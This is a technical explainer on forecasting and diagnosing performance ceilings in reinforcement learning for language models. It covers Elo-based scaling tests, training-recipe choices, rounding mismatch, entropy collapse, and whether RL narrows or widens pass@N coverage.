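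The newer study, published by Google DeepMind researchers in October 2026, uses *Elo*, the rating system from chess. Earlier work had found that the Elo of AlphaZero, a program for two-player board games, rises predictably with compute. The DeepMind team adapted the idea to two single-player games, the space shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. Each trained agent plays the same 1,024 game levels. For every pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a level wins that level, and a tie counts as half a win. The team then finds the ratings that best explain all the win rates, using

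P(agent 1 beats agent 2) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo₂ − Elo₁) / 400))

An invented example shows why this helps. Each agent below has ten times the compute of the one before.

| Agent | Mean return | Levels won against the previous agent | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | – | 0 |
| Second | 11 | 75% | 191 |
| Third | 30 | 75% | 382 |

The third agent has learned to open a door with large rewards behind it. A line through the first two agents' mean returns predicts 12 for the third, which is far too low. A line through their Elo ratings correctly predicts 382, because Elo depends on how often an agent does better, not on how much better it does.

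The team fitted a straight line between Elo and the logarithm of compute, using budgets from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations. At 10¹⁸, ten times the largest fitted budget, the forecast was 41 points too high for Starpilot and about 45 too low for Craftax. At 10¹⁹, a hundred times the largest fitted budget, it was about 80 points too high for both. With a gap of that size, an agent as good as the forecast would beat the real one on about 61% of levels. A similar line for mean return extrapolated worse in Starpilot and did not fit even the early data well in Craftax.

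An error of 80 points is small beside a predicted rise of about 450 to 480 points from the end of the window, but between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ the agents with the recommended model size gained less than the line implied. They gained 210 points in Starpilot, compared with an implied 241, and 123 in Craftax, compared with an implied 224. Performance in Craftax may have begun to flatten, which a straight line cannot capture.

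Results in Craftax were also irregular at low compute. A larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and beat it again at 10¹⁵. The researchers think the agents were giving up one rewarding skill, fighting enemies, while learning a better one, entering the dungeon. They left out the lowest compute budget when fitting the best training settings for Craftax, and they doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law.

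Elo has a drawback too, because it rates an agent only against the others in the comparison. A forecast of 2,267 therefore doesn't show how much of the game the agent will complete. A developer who has promised a certain pass rate would still need to convert the rating into one, and the jumps that Elo smooths away would return in the conversion.

### Planning a tenfold increase

The table collects the tests. Factors refer to compute unless the row says otherwise.

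| Study | Forecast | Window and test point | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues | Pass rate, 8B model | 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours | 2 | Followed the curve; refit moved the ceiling by 0.01 |
| Khatri and colleagues | Pass rate, Scout | 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours | 2.8 | Followed the curve |
| Khatri and colleagues | Pass rate, recipe variants | 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours | 2 | Followed their curves |
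| Cheng and colleagues | Five benchmarks, maths-only run | Step 200 to step 350 | Nearly 2 | Closer to log-linear; coding and planning erratic |
| Cheng and colleagues | Five benchmarks, maths and code | Step 200 to step 350 | Nearly 2 | Flattened; log-linear forecast too high |
| Tan and colleagues | Error rate, 3B to 72B models | First 29% of steps to the end | 3.4 (data) | Close match |
| Tan and colleagues | Learning rate k, 72B model | 32B to 72B parameters | 2.25 (model size) | 7% too high for the base model, about right for the tuned one |
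| *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* | Puzzle score of an omitted run | Other runs in the same set | Mostly interpolation | Good, given the pretraining loss |
| *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* | Elo, two games | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations | 10 | Errors of 41 and 45 points |
| *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* | Elo, two games | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations | 100 | About 80 points too high in both |

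A language model forecast's accuracy at two or three times the largest compute used in the fit is weak evidence that it will be accurate at ten times. Suppose the score is still rising and a log-linear forecast is 0.02 too high at twice the compute, which is close enough to count as accurate. If the error grows with the logarithm of compute, the forecast will be 0.066 too high at ten times.

Forecasting to ten times the compute is safer once a run's performance curve has flattened, but the extra compute then improves the model less. With the standard recipe of Khatri and colleagues, the model has made 90% of its eventual gain by 8,000 GPU-hours, so the forecast for 80,000 is close to the ceiling. The extra 72,000 GPU-hours would add only the last 10% of the gain, or about 0.03 in pass rate for a model that started at 0.30.

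Developers who train with much more compute will usually change something else about the run too, so the old curve no longer applies. Khatri and colleagues used a larger batch size for their longest run, and its fitted ceiling was 0.645. The curve for their standard batch size would have predicted a ceiling of 0.610.

The results from games do not fill the gap. The DeepMind researchers trained separate agents for each budget, and for each of seven budgets they tried 196 combinations of learning rate, batch size and model size. Forecasting from one run takes much less compute but does not show how the best settings change with scale. Work on pretraining suggests that this tuning matters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings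 per model size, they could not recover a usable law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. They still warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, used one set of settings for every model size.

A more defensible plan is to reach ten times the compute in three stages, each of which slightly more than doubles the total. Khatri and colleagues keep the learning rate constant, so their runs can continue from one stage to the next. After each stage, the developer can refit the curve, compare the log-linear and S-shaped forecasts, check the share of unfinished responses, and commit only the compute for the next stage.

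## Telling a real ceiling from one made by the training recipe

If the curve flattens at one of these stages, the developer has to find out whether more compute would be useless with any recipe or only with the current one. The fitted ceiling, A, can't settle this, since it describes one model trained in one way. Khatri and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 0.52 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with their baseline recipe. When they reduced rounding errors by raising the numerical precision of the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose to 0.61, with the same model, problems and scorer. A developer who stopped after the first fit would have wrongly attributed the lower ceiling to the model.

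### Choices that moved the ceiling

The precision test was one of a series in which the team changed one part of the baseline at a time. The loss function also made a large difference. By the time the policy learns from a response, it has usually changed a little since writing it, so the loss function weights each token by a ratio:

ρ = probability of the token now / probability when the policy wrote it

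The baseline's loss, DAPO, limits this ratio, a step known as *clipping*. If a token in a good response has a ratio above the upper limit, it drops out of the update. CISPO, the loss in MiniMax's recipe, caps the token's weight but keeps the token in the update. GSPO calculates one ratio for the whole response. CISPO and GSPO both had much higher fitted ceilings than DAPO.

Raising DAPO's upper limit also affected A, increasing it up to a point and then reducing it. CISPO gave about the same results with caps of 4, 5 and 8, so a developer using it is less likely to create a low ceiling by accident.

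A larger batch and a longer response limit each raised the ceiling to 0.645, but both look like mistakes on a smaller budget. The scores in this table come from the team's fitted curves, assuming a starting pass rate of 0.30.

| Recipe | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Ceiling, A | Score at 16,000 GPU-hours | Score at 100,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (batch size 768, responses up to 14,000 tokens) | 2,542 | 0.610 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
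| Batch size 2,048 | 10,909 | 0.645 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Responses up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 0.645 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

At 16,000 GPU-hours the standard run has almost stopped improving, but it is still ahead by 0.07. The other two overtake it between 30,000 and 40,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the three recipes at 16,000 would reject both changes that raise the ceiling.

With small batches, the team saw scores on outside benchmarks stall early while the held-out score was still rising. Larger batches also avoided this stall. The cause is unclear, and the fitted curve doesn't show the stall, so a forecast can predict the held-out score correctly even after the model has stopped improving on the tasks the developer cares about.

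Most other choices mainly changed the speed of training. Three ways of scaling the advantages gave similar results. With the total batch size fixed, the team tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 responses per prompt, and the ceilings ranged from 0.585 to 0.610 with no clear trend. A streaming set-up, in which machines keep generating responses while the policy updates, reached about the same ceiling much sooner because the machines spent less time idle.

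Two changes to the data are harder to classify. One left out prompts on which every response earned the same reward. The other stopped using a prompt once the policy had solved it in at least 90% of attempts. Both raised the ceiling when the team added them to the baseline, but neither had much effect on it in the final recipe.

### Why the same changes mattered less in the combined recipe

After these tests, the team combined the best options into one recipe and compared it with the variants described earlier, each with one part changed back to an older choice. Nearly all the variants had ceilings within the error margin of 0.02. Going back from CISPO to DAPO lowered B, the steepness of the curve, from 2.01 to 1.77 but left the ceiling about the same. Even the precision fix, which had raised the ceiling by 0.09 in the earlier tests, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model,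 though it still helped the larger model, Scout.

One explanation is that several of the improvements protect against the same problem, so removing any one of them does little harm while the others remain. Khatri and colleagues favour a similar explanation, and note that the precision fix brings large gains with DAPO-style losses because it makes training more stable. Another possibility is that the baseline's ceilings were inaccurate. They come from short fitting windows, and the figure of 0.52 may partly reflect a run that was beginning to fail.

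The published results don't separate these explanations, which may both be true. Either way, a developer shouldn't expect a change that adds 0.09 to a weak recipe to add 0.09 to a strong one. There is also more reason to suspect that the recipe caused a low ceiling when it lacks these protections.

### How rounding errors distort an update

The program that generates responses and the one that updates the policy load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so their token probabilities differ slightly. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the responses therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, even when no update has taken place in between.

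Suppose the generating program gives a rare token a probability of 0.010 and the training program gives it 0.014. If the loss compares these two numbers, the ratio is 1.4 before the policy is updated, which is already above DAPO's usual upper limit of 1.28. If the response was right, clipping removes the token from the update. If the response was wrong, the token stays in the update with a weight of 1.4, so the penalty is 40% too strong. CISPO would keep the token in both cases, which is probably one reason the precision fix matters less with that loss.

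The fix comes from MiniMax, whose paper *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a run in which the mismatch "prevented reward growth". The company's engineers checked the model layer by layer and traced most of the error to very large values in the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. After they computed that layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs, the two sets of probabilities agreed more closely and the reward rose.

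Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that a 32-bit output layer does not always prevent collapse. They trace the problem to BF16, the 16-bit number format that most developers use. The next number after 1 that BF16 can represent is 1.0078. In FP16, an older format of the same size, it is 1.00098, so rounding errors are about eight times smaller. FP16 covers a much narrower range of values, so developers have to rescale some quantities during training to stay within it. Switching to FP16 made training more stable with several algorithms and model families. Rounding errors do their damage by making many training updates slightly wrong. The format made little difference to a finished model's answers. One small model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in BF16 and 30.9% in FP16.

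The cleanest test is in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026). The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model twice, generating its responses once with vLLM, a standard program, and once with a program they built to match the training program's probabilities exactly. The vLLM run improved until about step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The matched run went on to reach a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

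Only the mismatch differed between the two runs, so this is strong evidence that rounding alone can ruin training. However, the mismatched run collapsed, and a false ceiling would look different. A test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model came closer to a false ceiling. With one common way of handling the probabilities, the reward dropped to roughly 0.4 but not to zero, while the matched run stayed around 0.93. The researchers think that the updates improved the policy as the training program computes it, but that these improvements did not fully carry over to the generating program. In the first ten steps of a related run, 17.3% of the tokens they checked changed probability in the wrong direction, compared with none when the programs matched.

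Developers can also correct for the mismatch instead of removing it, by reweighting or discarding the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two programs. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) lists other remedies. For mixture-of-experts models, the training program can send each token to the same experts the generating program used, since a tiny numerical difference may otherwise send it to a different part of the network.

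### When the policy stops exploring

A run can also flatten because the policy has become too sure of itself. *Policy entropy* measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token. For a single choice it is

H = −Σ p × ln p

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and p is each one's probability. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.693 nats. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is 0.056. Researchers average this over many positions in many responses.

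When entropy is close to zero, 16 attempts at a problem are nearly identical. They tend to be all correct or all incorrect, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) makes this point mathematically, arguing that low entropy limits how large an update can be unless entropy is controlled.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked entropy in 11 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. It fell sharply at the start of every run. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. They found that a simple formula connects the two:

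R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is the score on test problems, and a and b are fitted constants. Entropy can't go below zero, and exp(0) is 1, so the highest score the formula allows is b − a.

Suppose a run scores 0.35 when its entropy is 0.6 and 0.45 when its entropy is 0.3. Then

a = (0.45 − 0.35) / (exp(0.6) − exp(0.3)) = 0.10 / (1.822 − 1.350) = 0.212

b = 0.45 + 0.212 × 1.350 = 0.736

and the ceiling is 0.736 − 0.212 = 0.524. The first 0.3 nats of lost entropy came with a gain of 0.10, but losing the remaining 0.3 would add only 0.074.

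To test the formula as a forecast, the team fitted it to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models and predicted scores over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding, which is impressive for such an early fit. But the formula has no term for compute. It predicts the score at a given level of entropy but not when the policy will reach that level, so a developer planning a budget still needs one of the curves fitted to compute.

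Experiments by Cui and colleagues show that the plateau can move, even though three different RL algorithms gave the same fitted curve. They concluded that a and b depend on the model and its training data, which would make b − a look like a real ceiling, but the formula describes runs without entropy control.

Their method starts from the reason entropy falls. For a simplified policy, the change in one update is approximately

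change in H ≈ −η × Cov(ln p, p × advantage)

where η is the learning rate and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. Take a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which has an entropy of 0.325. If the likely token leads to right answers and its probability rises to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.199. If the rare token turns out to be better and the likely one drops to 0.8, entropy rises to 0.500. A trained model's first choice is usually a good one, so the first case is more common. In the team's measurements the covariance stayed positive throughout training.

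A few tokens account for much of the effect. In the first step of one run, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. The team tried two remedies. Clip-Cov leaves out a small random sample of the high-covariance tokens, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. With KL-Cov, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2% over seven maths benchmarks, compared with 45.8% without it, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.6%, compared with 38.6%. The runs without KL-Cov used the same models and data, so at least part of their plateau came from the recipe.

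A more obvious remedy, adding a reward for high entropy, worked badly. Small bonuses had little effect, and a large one sent entropy out of control. An intermediate one kept entropy steady but didn't improve the score.

### Why low entropy is not a diagnosis

Entropy and score often level off together, but later work has weakened the case that one causes the other. Khatri and colleagues compared runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. Entropy was almost the same at each step in both runs, but the run with the larger batch scored much higher on outside benchmarks throughout. The formula relating score to entropy can fit both runs only if a or b changes with batch size, so these constants can't depend on the model and data alone.

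In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave out rewards at random. Random rewards are unrelated to how likely a response was, so the covariance between the two is zero on average and entropy should have stayed constant, but clipping pushed it down. They also found that lower entropy was not enough to improve scores.

According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), clipping at the lower limit tends to raise entropy, while clipping at the upper limit tends to reduce it. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that loosening the upper limit lets through more of the updates that increase entropy. Entropy collapse may therefore be a side effect of how the clipping limits are set.

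Entropy can also grow too large. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using DAPO with its looser upper clipping limit, which developers use to prevent entropy collapse. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80. After step 100 it was still high and erratic, but the score had levelled off. Most of the increase in entropy came from responses with negative advantages.

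Their remedy changes how the algorithm calculates advantages. The usual method compares each response's reward with the prompt's average, so a hard prompt with one success in 16 attempts produces 15 negative advantages. The new method compares rewards with a threshold instead, so the policy learns only from its successes on hard prompts and only from its failures on easy ones. With a well-chosen threshold, about 80% of responses have no effect on the update, but entropy stays steadier and the score keeps rising for longer. Adjusting DAPO's upper clipping limit alone did not remove the plateau.

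Even steady token entropy can mislead, because it measures variety in wording rather than in ideas. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a constructed example in which entropy over tokens rose from 6.85 to 7.27 while entropy over solution strategies fell from 2.77 to 2.14.

### Checks for a flattened run

These checks start with the cheapest. The later ones need new training runs.

1. Repeat the evaluation with more samples, and confirm that the sampling settings and the code that extracts answers haven't changed. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide based on failed runs, describes a ranking from 36 samples that changed when the evaluation grew to 500.

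2. Look at the share of responses that hit the length limit. If it is rising towards the 10–15% at which training tended to break down, try a longer limit.

3. Count the prompts on which every attempt earns the same reward. If the policy solves most of them every time, it needs harder problems. If it fails most of them every time, Verma suggests asking first whether the task is within the model's reach at all.

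4. Give the generating and training programs the same parameters and the same responses, and compare their token probabilities. Look at the largest differences as well as the average. In the zero-mismatch study the average was small, but for some tokens one program's probability was almost 2.7 times the other's. The usual KL estimates stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

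5. Plot entropy next to the score. If both have flattened and entropy is near zero, try a looser upper clipping limit or KL-Cov. If entropy is high and erratic, more exploration is unlikely to help, and the treatment of wrong answers is a better place to look. Use some prompts from outside the training subject too, because entropy falls faster on familiar ones, as *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports.

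6. Test saved copies of the model from several points in the run on outside benchmarks. If those scores flattened long before the held-out score did, try a larger batch.

7. Return to a copy saved before the curve flattened and start several new branches. Keep the old recipe in one, and in each of the others change one thing: precision, loss function, batch size or response length. Fit a curve to each branch and ignore differences in the ceiling of less than 0.02. Don't reject a larger batch or longer responses just because they start slowly.

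8. If every branch levels off at about the same score, the limit may lie in the starting model or the training problems.

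## Whether the starting model sets the ceiling

Researchers disagree about how much the starting model limits an RL run. Some think RL only makes a model produce its existing good answers more often, so the score can't rise above the share of problems the model could already solve with enough attempts. Others think a long enough run can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, even with many attempts.

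Most of the evidence comes from giving a model many attempts at each problem. *Pass@N* is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in N attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate. Pass@N at a large N measures *coverage*, the range of problems the model can solve at all. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

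and Pass@N is the average of this over all the problems.

RL can raise Pass@1 while reducing coverage. For example, it might raise the starting model's probability of solving one problem from 0.3 to 0.9 but lower its probability of solving another from 0.01 to 0.

| Attempts (N) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@N, starting model | 0.155 | 0.400 | 0.573 | 0.737 | 1.000 |
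| Pass@N, after RL | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

RL almost triples Pass@1, but the starting model overtakes the RL-trained model when each gets eight attempts, and it is almost certain to solve both problems within 1,024 attempts. A developer who tracks only Pass@1 won't notice that the RL-trained model no longer solves the second problem.

### Evidence that RL narrows coverage

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this reversal in real models. They compared RL-trained models with their starting models on maths, coding and visual reasoning, using the same prompts for both. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and physics problems, a starting model with 32 billion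 parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it at several points during training, both on those problems and on 821 new ones. The scores are percentages.

| Training steps | 0 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, training problems | 9.9 | 26.1 | 33.6 | 42.5 |
| Pass@1, new problems | 10.2 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
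| Pass@256, training problems | 67.2 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Pass@256, new problems | 69.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 | 63.9 |

Pass@1 rose on both the training problems and new ones, while coverage fell on both. After step 150, Pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems and 3.2 points on new ones.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was already there before RL, and their best evidence is the models' responses. On AIME 2024, one starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems given many attempts. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. For two of the problems, they also measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives a response a high probability. The RL-trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the starting model as the starting model's own most typical responses.

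A sample of two problems is small, and perplexity averages over the whole response. If a 1,000-token response contains one step that the starting model would take only once in 1,000 tries, that step raises the perplexity by just 0.7%. A response can therefore look typical even if its decisive step is very rare.

Loss of entropy explains only part of the narrowing. When the team made the RL-trained model's sampling more random, so that its entropy matched the starting model's, its coverage was still lower than the starting model's. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised Pass@N at every N they tested. The 7-billion-parameter network could therefore learn abilities that RL had not given it.

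### What longer training changed

The best-known counterexample is ProRL (prolonged RL), which Nvidia researchers developed in 2025. They suspected that earlier runs had trained on too few subjects and stopped too soon, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on maths, code, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. To keep the model exploring, they used a looser upper clipping limit and a KL penalty, and periodically reset the reference model from which the penalty measures drift. They reported that this training widened coverage, especially on tasks where the starting model had been weak.

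Some of the same researchers later counted the gains and losses question by question. In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues gave ProRL and its starting model the same number of attempts at each of 3,404 questions, from 1,024 to 16,384 depending on the task. The first version of ProRL solved 36 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 163 that the starting model did solve. A second version gained 48 and lost 175.

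Luck accounts for some of these changes, because a model that solves a question about once in 1,000 attempts may easily miss it in the next 1,000. But luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, and here there were more than three times as many losses as gains.

The result varied a lot by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised Pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but the starting model and the ProRL model both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so RL had made an existing ability reliable. On three other puzzle types, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a leg-counting puzzle, it scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the starting model scored 40%.

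Coverage can also widen for a while and then shrink. Wu and colleagues followed another run, which used the DAPO recipe, for 300 steps. On AIME 2025, Pass@256 rose from 70.0% to 73.3% at some intermediate checkpoints but ended at 66.7%, a difference of one or two problems out of 30. The fall was clearer on the larger OlympiadBench, from 88.0% to 79.7%.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In all these comparisons, a problem counts as solved when the final answer is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that with hundreds of attempts a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of producing the right answer to a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts.

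They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a version trained by DAPO. On the ordinary measure, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts increased. On the stricter one, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The two models differed little or not at all on MATH500 and AMC23, which the starting model could already solve in a few attempts, and RL training brought no improvement on Minerva.

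Rewarding only correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of responses use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10%. The average reward is 0.26, so a sound response has an average advantage of +0.64 and a flawed one −0.16. Training then favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. This works only if sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to produce the right answer. If a shortcut succeeds more often, the same update strengthens the shortcut.

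The objection weakens the evidence from maths but doesn't refute the case for narrowing. Yue and colleagues had already read the correct responses to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 that the starting model had solved. They saw the same reversal in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Better reasoning on a problem also need not be new reasoning, since RL may only have made a rare sound solution common.

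### Why rare successes are hard to learn from

The policy learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. If it solves a problem once in 100 tries on average, a group of 16 attempts has only a 15% chance of including at least one success. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 tries, the chance falls to 1.6%, and the policy would need about 63 groups, on average, to get its first success.

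Meanwhile, the policy keeps learning from more common successes. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so making one response more likely takes probability from others, some of which may be correct responses the policy has not sampled. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified single update and shows that this effect can reduce the total probability of correct responses. The effect shrinks as the number of samples grows, because fewer correct responses go unsampled.

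The second version of ProRL levelled off after about 3,000 steps with 16 responses per prompt. Continuing training with 512 responses per prompt raised the average maths score from 61.69 to 62.85, while continuing with 16 raised it to 62.02. The difference is less than one point, but it suggests that the training recipe caused at least part of the plateau.

According to the analysis, the advantage of larger groups is that each update does less damage to correct answers the policy has missed. Larger groups don't reduce the compute needed to find rare successes. A group of 512 has a 40% chance of including a one-in-1,000 success, but generating it takes as much compute as generating 32 groups of 16.

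### How coverage can move either way

Cheng and colleagues gave their Qwen3 model 1,024 attempts per problem before and after RL training on maths, and found both gains and losses.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
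| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

BoxNet is a planning puzzle in which the model must move boxes to their targets. The model's Pass@1024 on BoxNet reached 67% when the training set included some code.

The AIME figures are weak evidence in either direction. The fall on AIME 2024 comes from two problems, one of which the starting model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. The rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems, one of which the trained model solved 24 times and the other once. A model that fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem could still have a true success rate as high as 0.29%.

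Other changes are too large to be luck. One coding problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a long list. The starting model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training on maths and code, every program the model wrote was too slow. In the other direction, Gemma 3 went from 0 to 749 successes on one BoxNet puzzle after maths training.

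The team used another language model to label the strategy in each of the model's responses, with 16 responses to each of 240 questions before RL and 16 after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 responses to the same question. On one coding question, for example, all 16 of the starting model's responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's used a faster binary search.

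Those strategies may not be new to the model. If the starting model uses a strategy 5% of the time, that strategy has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. A second batch of 16 from the starting model would also contain some strategies missing from the first, so 12.7% overstates how many strategies RL introduced.

Their theory, in which the policy picks a strategy and then carries it out, shows how coverage can change without any new strategies. On each new problem, RL favours the strategies that training on similar problems has supported most, and only some of these will work.

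Coverage, measured by pass@N, drops by more than α/2 when two conditions both hold. First, on at least a share α of the benchmark's problems, none of the favoured strategies works. Second, the starting model's success rate was above ln(4/α)/N on at least a share 1 − α/4 of the problems.

With α = 0.2 and N = 1,024, RL removes every working strategy on at least 20% of the problems, so the trained model fails on at least 20% of them. The starting model had a success rate of 0.29% or less on no more than 5% of problems. It may fail on all of those, and on each of the rest its chance of failing 1,024 times in a row is less than 5%, so it fails on less than 10% of problems overall. RL therefore lowers coverage by more than 10 percentage points.

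Coverage (pass@N) rises by more than α/4 if the starting model has a success rate of 1/(4N) or less on at least a share α of problems, and the trained model has a rate of ln(4/α)/N or less on no more than α/4 of all problems. With N = 1,024 and α = 20%, the starting model solves at least 20% of the problems no more than once in 4,096 attempts on average. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, it should fail on at least three quarters of those, or 15% of the benchmark. The trained model should fail on less than 10%, so RL adds more than 5 percentage points of coverage.

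The theorem assumes that a response succeeds whenever its strategy is valid, and it describes where training ends up as the KL penalty approaches zero. Developers also can't know beforehand which strategies RL will favour. But they can measure the starting model's success rates, and these show which changes are possible. Coverage had almost no room to grow on MATH500, where the starting model eventually solved 97.8% of problems, but it had more room on BoxNet, where the starting model had failed on 66 of 100.

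*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports a similar split in chess. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model was already likely to play. On hard puzzles, it raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never played, but it also reinforced wrong moves. In the larger models, Pass@1 kept rising while Pass@16 stayed almost flat.

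### Forecasts at ten times the compute

If RL only sharpens existing abilities, the starting model's coverage is an upper limit on Pass@1 that the developer can estimate before training, though the limit may be very loose. In the run by Yue and colleagues, the starting model solved 69.1% of new problems within 256 attempts, while Pass@1 after 450 steps was 28.3%. Pass@1 had nearly stopped rising about 41 points below the limit, so a shortage of solvable problems can't have caused the slowdown.

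*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a model got right only after RL. The starting model could solve all of them within 64 attempts, which supports the sharpening view. Yet a run that seemed to have levelled off at an accuracy of 0.300 reached 0.408 after another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. So even if RL adds no abilities, a run that has plateaued may still be far from the limit.

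Coverage is therefore more useful for questioning a high forecast than for making one. If a fitted curve has a ceiling of 0.80 and the starting model solves 60% of the held-out problems in 1,024 attempts, the forecast depends on the model learning to solve problems that it now almost never or never solves. Coverage is useless for this purpose on multiple-choice tests, because enough random guesses will eventually answer every question correctly.

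If RL can add abilities, the starting model's coverage does not set a ceiling, and the score may rise again after an S-curve has flattened. How much ten times the compute would help depends on how rare the missing successes are. Suppose a run passes through its training problems ten times, making 16 attempts at each problem per pass. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, the run has a 15% chance of solving it at least once. With 100 passes, the chance is 80%. For a problem the policy solves once in 100,000 tries, 100 passes give a 1.6% chance. The longer run therefore reaches problems whose successes are about ten times as rare, or rarer still if practice on easier problems makes harder ones more solvable.

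The choice of score matters too. For developers who sample many answers and use a checker to pick a correct one, the score to forecast is Pass@N, and ten times the training compute could lower it while raising Pass@1.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, come closest to an experiment that could settle the dispute. They trained 100-million-parameter models on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which excludes lucky guesses.

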